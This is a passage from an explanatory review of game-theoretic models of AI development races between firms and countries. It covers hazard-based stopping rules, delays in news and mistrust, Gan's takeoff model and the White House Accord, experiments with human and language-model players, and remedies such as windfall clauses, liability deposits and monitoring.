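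The race can also end earlier, but not before the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. A firm with that lead already has most of the market, so it has less to gain from further progress. In the example, that point comes after about 1.9 units.

A higher hazard ends the race sooner in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because when one firm stops at the upper limit, its rival stops too, which removes the danger. It has no effect in Tan's model, because the rival deploys even if the other side holds back.

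That changes if technology already built stays dangerous after development ends. Stopping then protects a firm only from *further increases* in the hazard, so the rule becomes to stop when

profit growth ≤ (growth of the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard)

A constant hazard can't stop the race, however severe it is, because stopping the race depends on the hazard growing from one stage to the next. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every stage makes the race longer, since firms that will probably be wiped out anyway have little future income to protect.

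### Slow news and mistrust

A firm can follow its rival's example only if it learns that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which this news arrives after a random delay. In their numerical example, development is already dangerous enough that each firm would want to stop if the other did. If time is measured in years, stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit to each firm, racing until disaster is worth about 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival never notices is worth about 0.7 times.

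If the average delay is more than 15 years, racing forever is stable and makes disaster certain. Stopping together is also stable, so the result depends on what the firms expect each other to do. If the average delay is shorter, the race always ends.

Fifteen years is a surprisingly long delay, since a race in this example lasts only a year on average before disaster. The rival has about a 6% chance of hearing the news before disaster occurs. That chance is enough to make stopping worthwhile, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. If the news arrives sooner, each firm would still rather stop second, so the race may go somewhat too far. This excess is roughly proportional to the delay.

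Mistrust can do more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. With an average delay of two years, the same example gives these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what they expect |
| Above 17.4% | May stop at once, and the chance that they race for ever has a limit |

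At a 50% chance of rationality, that limit is about 4%. The exact percentages depend on the example's large reward for stopping together, and a smaller reward would require more trust.

When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse. If the chance that the rival is rational is about 8.3%, an average delay of three years allows both firms to stop at once. Shortening the delay to one year rules this out, because each firm then loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 years.

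### Prizes, shared danger and the White House Accord

The models differ on whether danger slows a race, but in all of them the reward for being first speeds it up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to the Armstrong model. According to Gan's summary, the paper finds that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

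Gan's model separates the incentives to race. Three laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slowing down allows more safety research before each new level of capability. The question is how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before a laboratory will accept it:

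| Reason to resist a month's delay | Reduction in hazard required |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
| The laboratory counts only a third of the danger its speed adds | 0.50% |
| Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the prize | 7.5% |
| Total for a racing laboratory | about 8.3% |

If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, any delay that reduced the hazard by 0.25% would be worthwhile, because all the danger would count and one of them would win the prize at any speed. The risk of a shared catastrophe still affects each laboratory's decision, because each runs its own project and can lower the total danger by slowing down. But a laboratory gives that benefit only a third of its full weight.

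| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing for a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize appears to be the main cause of the extra risk, but the size of its effect depends on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at that speed. Discounting and the neglected danger explain less than a tenth of the incentive needed, so the contest had to supply the rest. The contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. If the chance of catastrophe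 is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%.

In September 2026 Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits at four levels, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

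The audits could still reduce the danger by making laboratories do more safety work. If every laboratory in the model had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. If they kept to a common pace and used the same 25% for safety, the chance would fall to 4.1%.

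A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a rule binding everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately and in full would have the same effect as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each laboratory's work would move everyone towards the danger. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

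### How people and language models race

All these models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a two-player race. In each round, each participant chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

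A winner who had played Unsafe then kept either everything or nothing. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas the catastrophe in Tan's model is shared.

The researchers had planned to test whether people played Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and whether those who disliked risk played it less. They found no difference between the two risk levels, and attitudes to risk did not predict choices. A calculation from the rules suggests why the risk level might have mattered so little. It shows a player's expected earnings if both players make the same choice in every round:

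| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whether the opponent plays Safe or Unsafe, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other's choice. These are coordination problems, like the running bet with *L* at 75, where a player's choice depends mostly on what they expect the other to do.

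The participants' behaviour fits this. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs, the odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the first-round choice. For participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of a lead disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

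Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave seven language models the same game, along with versions for three to five players. They first checked the models' understanding with 41 questions about the rules, the state of play and the payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic or changing the codes they used to answer could change their later moves, even though the game was the same.

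Models that played Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to an opponent's last move and to being behind. In the larger races, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts they tested. The study gives little reason to substitute language models for people in race experiments. It also gives some reason to check that an AI agent understands a race before drawing conclusions from how it plays.

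### Sharing the prize, charging for harm and watching rivals

In the running bet with *L* at 60, both developers attempt although both would prefer restraint. Each remedy below changes a different part of the game, and the table shows how much of it is needed:

| Remedy | Makes mutual restraint stable | Stops both attempting from being stable |
|---|---|---|
| A lone winner pays the other developer | 10 points | 19 points |
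| A developer who causes a partial success pays a fine | 7.5 points | 14.25 points |
| Each developer may see the other start in time to join in | 9% chance | Never |

Losing the race is less bad for a team if the winner shares the prize. Bova and colleagues add a *windfall clause* to the Armstrong model. Under this clause, proposed by O'Keefe and others in 2020, firms promise to give away much of any enormous profits they make from AI. In one example, the leading team is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.8, and every team values the donations at 80% of the value of keeping the money.

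| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Even the winner does better under a clause that commits it to giving most of the prize away, because the prize is much more likely to survive. Bova and colleagues find that signing is more attractive when the race is more dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. They suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. Enforcement is the weak point, since a firm that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

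In Tan's model, closing the suicide region requires giving the follower 45% of the prize if each country loses 100 in a catastrophe, and 49.5% if each loses 1,000. The running bet needs a smaller transfer because a developer who holds back also makes a partial success less likely. If holding back doesn't reduce the danger, a share of the prize is the only reason to wait.

Liability makes the catastrophe worse for whoever causes it than for everyone else, so it no longer cancels out of the calculation. Tan calculates that the leader must face a penalty of 2*D*, twice the loss each country suffers in the catastrophe. He accepts that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, and that nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. He therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. However,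 his formula applies the penalty only when the AI turns out to be misaligned. If a developer forfeits the deposit for any uncertified launch, the deposit can be smaller, and would equal *D* with an even chance of alignment.

Unlike sharing the prize of full success, a fine that applies only to partial success gives a developer an extra reason to choose a design that fails harmlessly instead of half working. But the fine also gives the developer a reason to hide a partial success, as does a bonus paid only for full success.

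Monitoring lets each side respond to what the other is doing, without changing the payoffs. In the running example, a developer who starts alone expects to gain 3, but expects to lose 30.3 if the rival notices and joins in. The rival's threat to join in is believable because holding back would leave it with −36. A chance of about 9% that the rival notices in time is enough to deter a developer from starting. Once both expect a race, however, monitoring gives neither a reason to stop.

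Tan expects monitoring to slow a race while the rival is clearly years from success, but to speed it up near the end, because a country that can see it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system immediately. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that the trailing country has something to gain by waiting.
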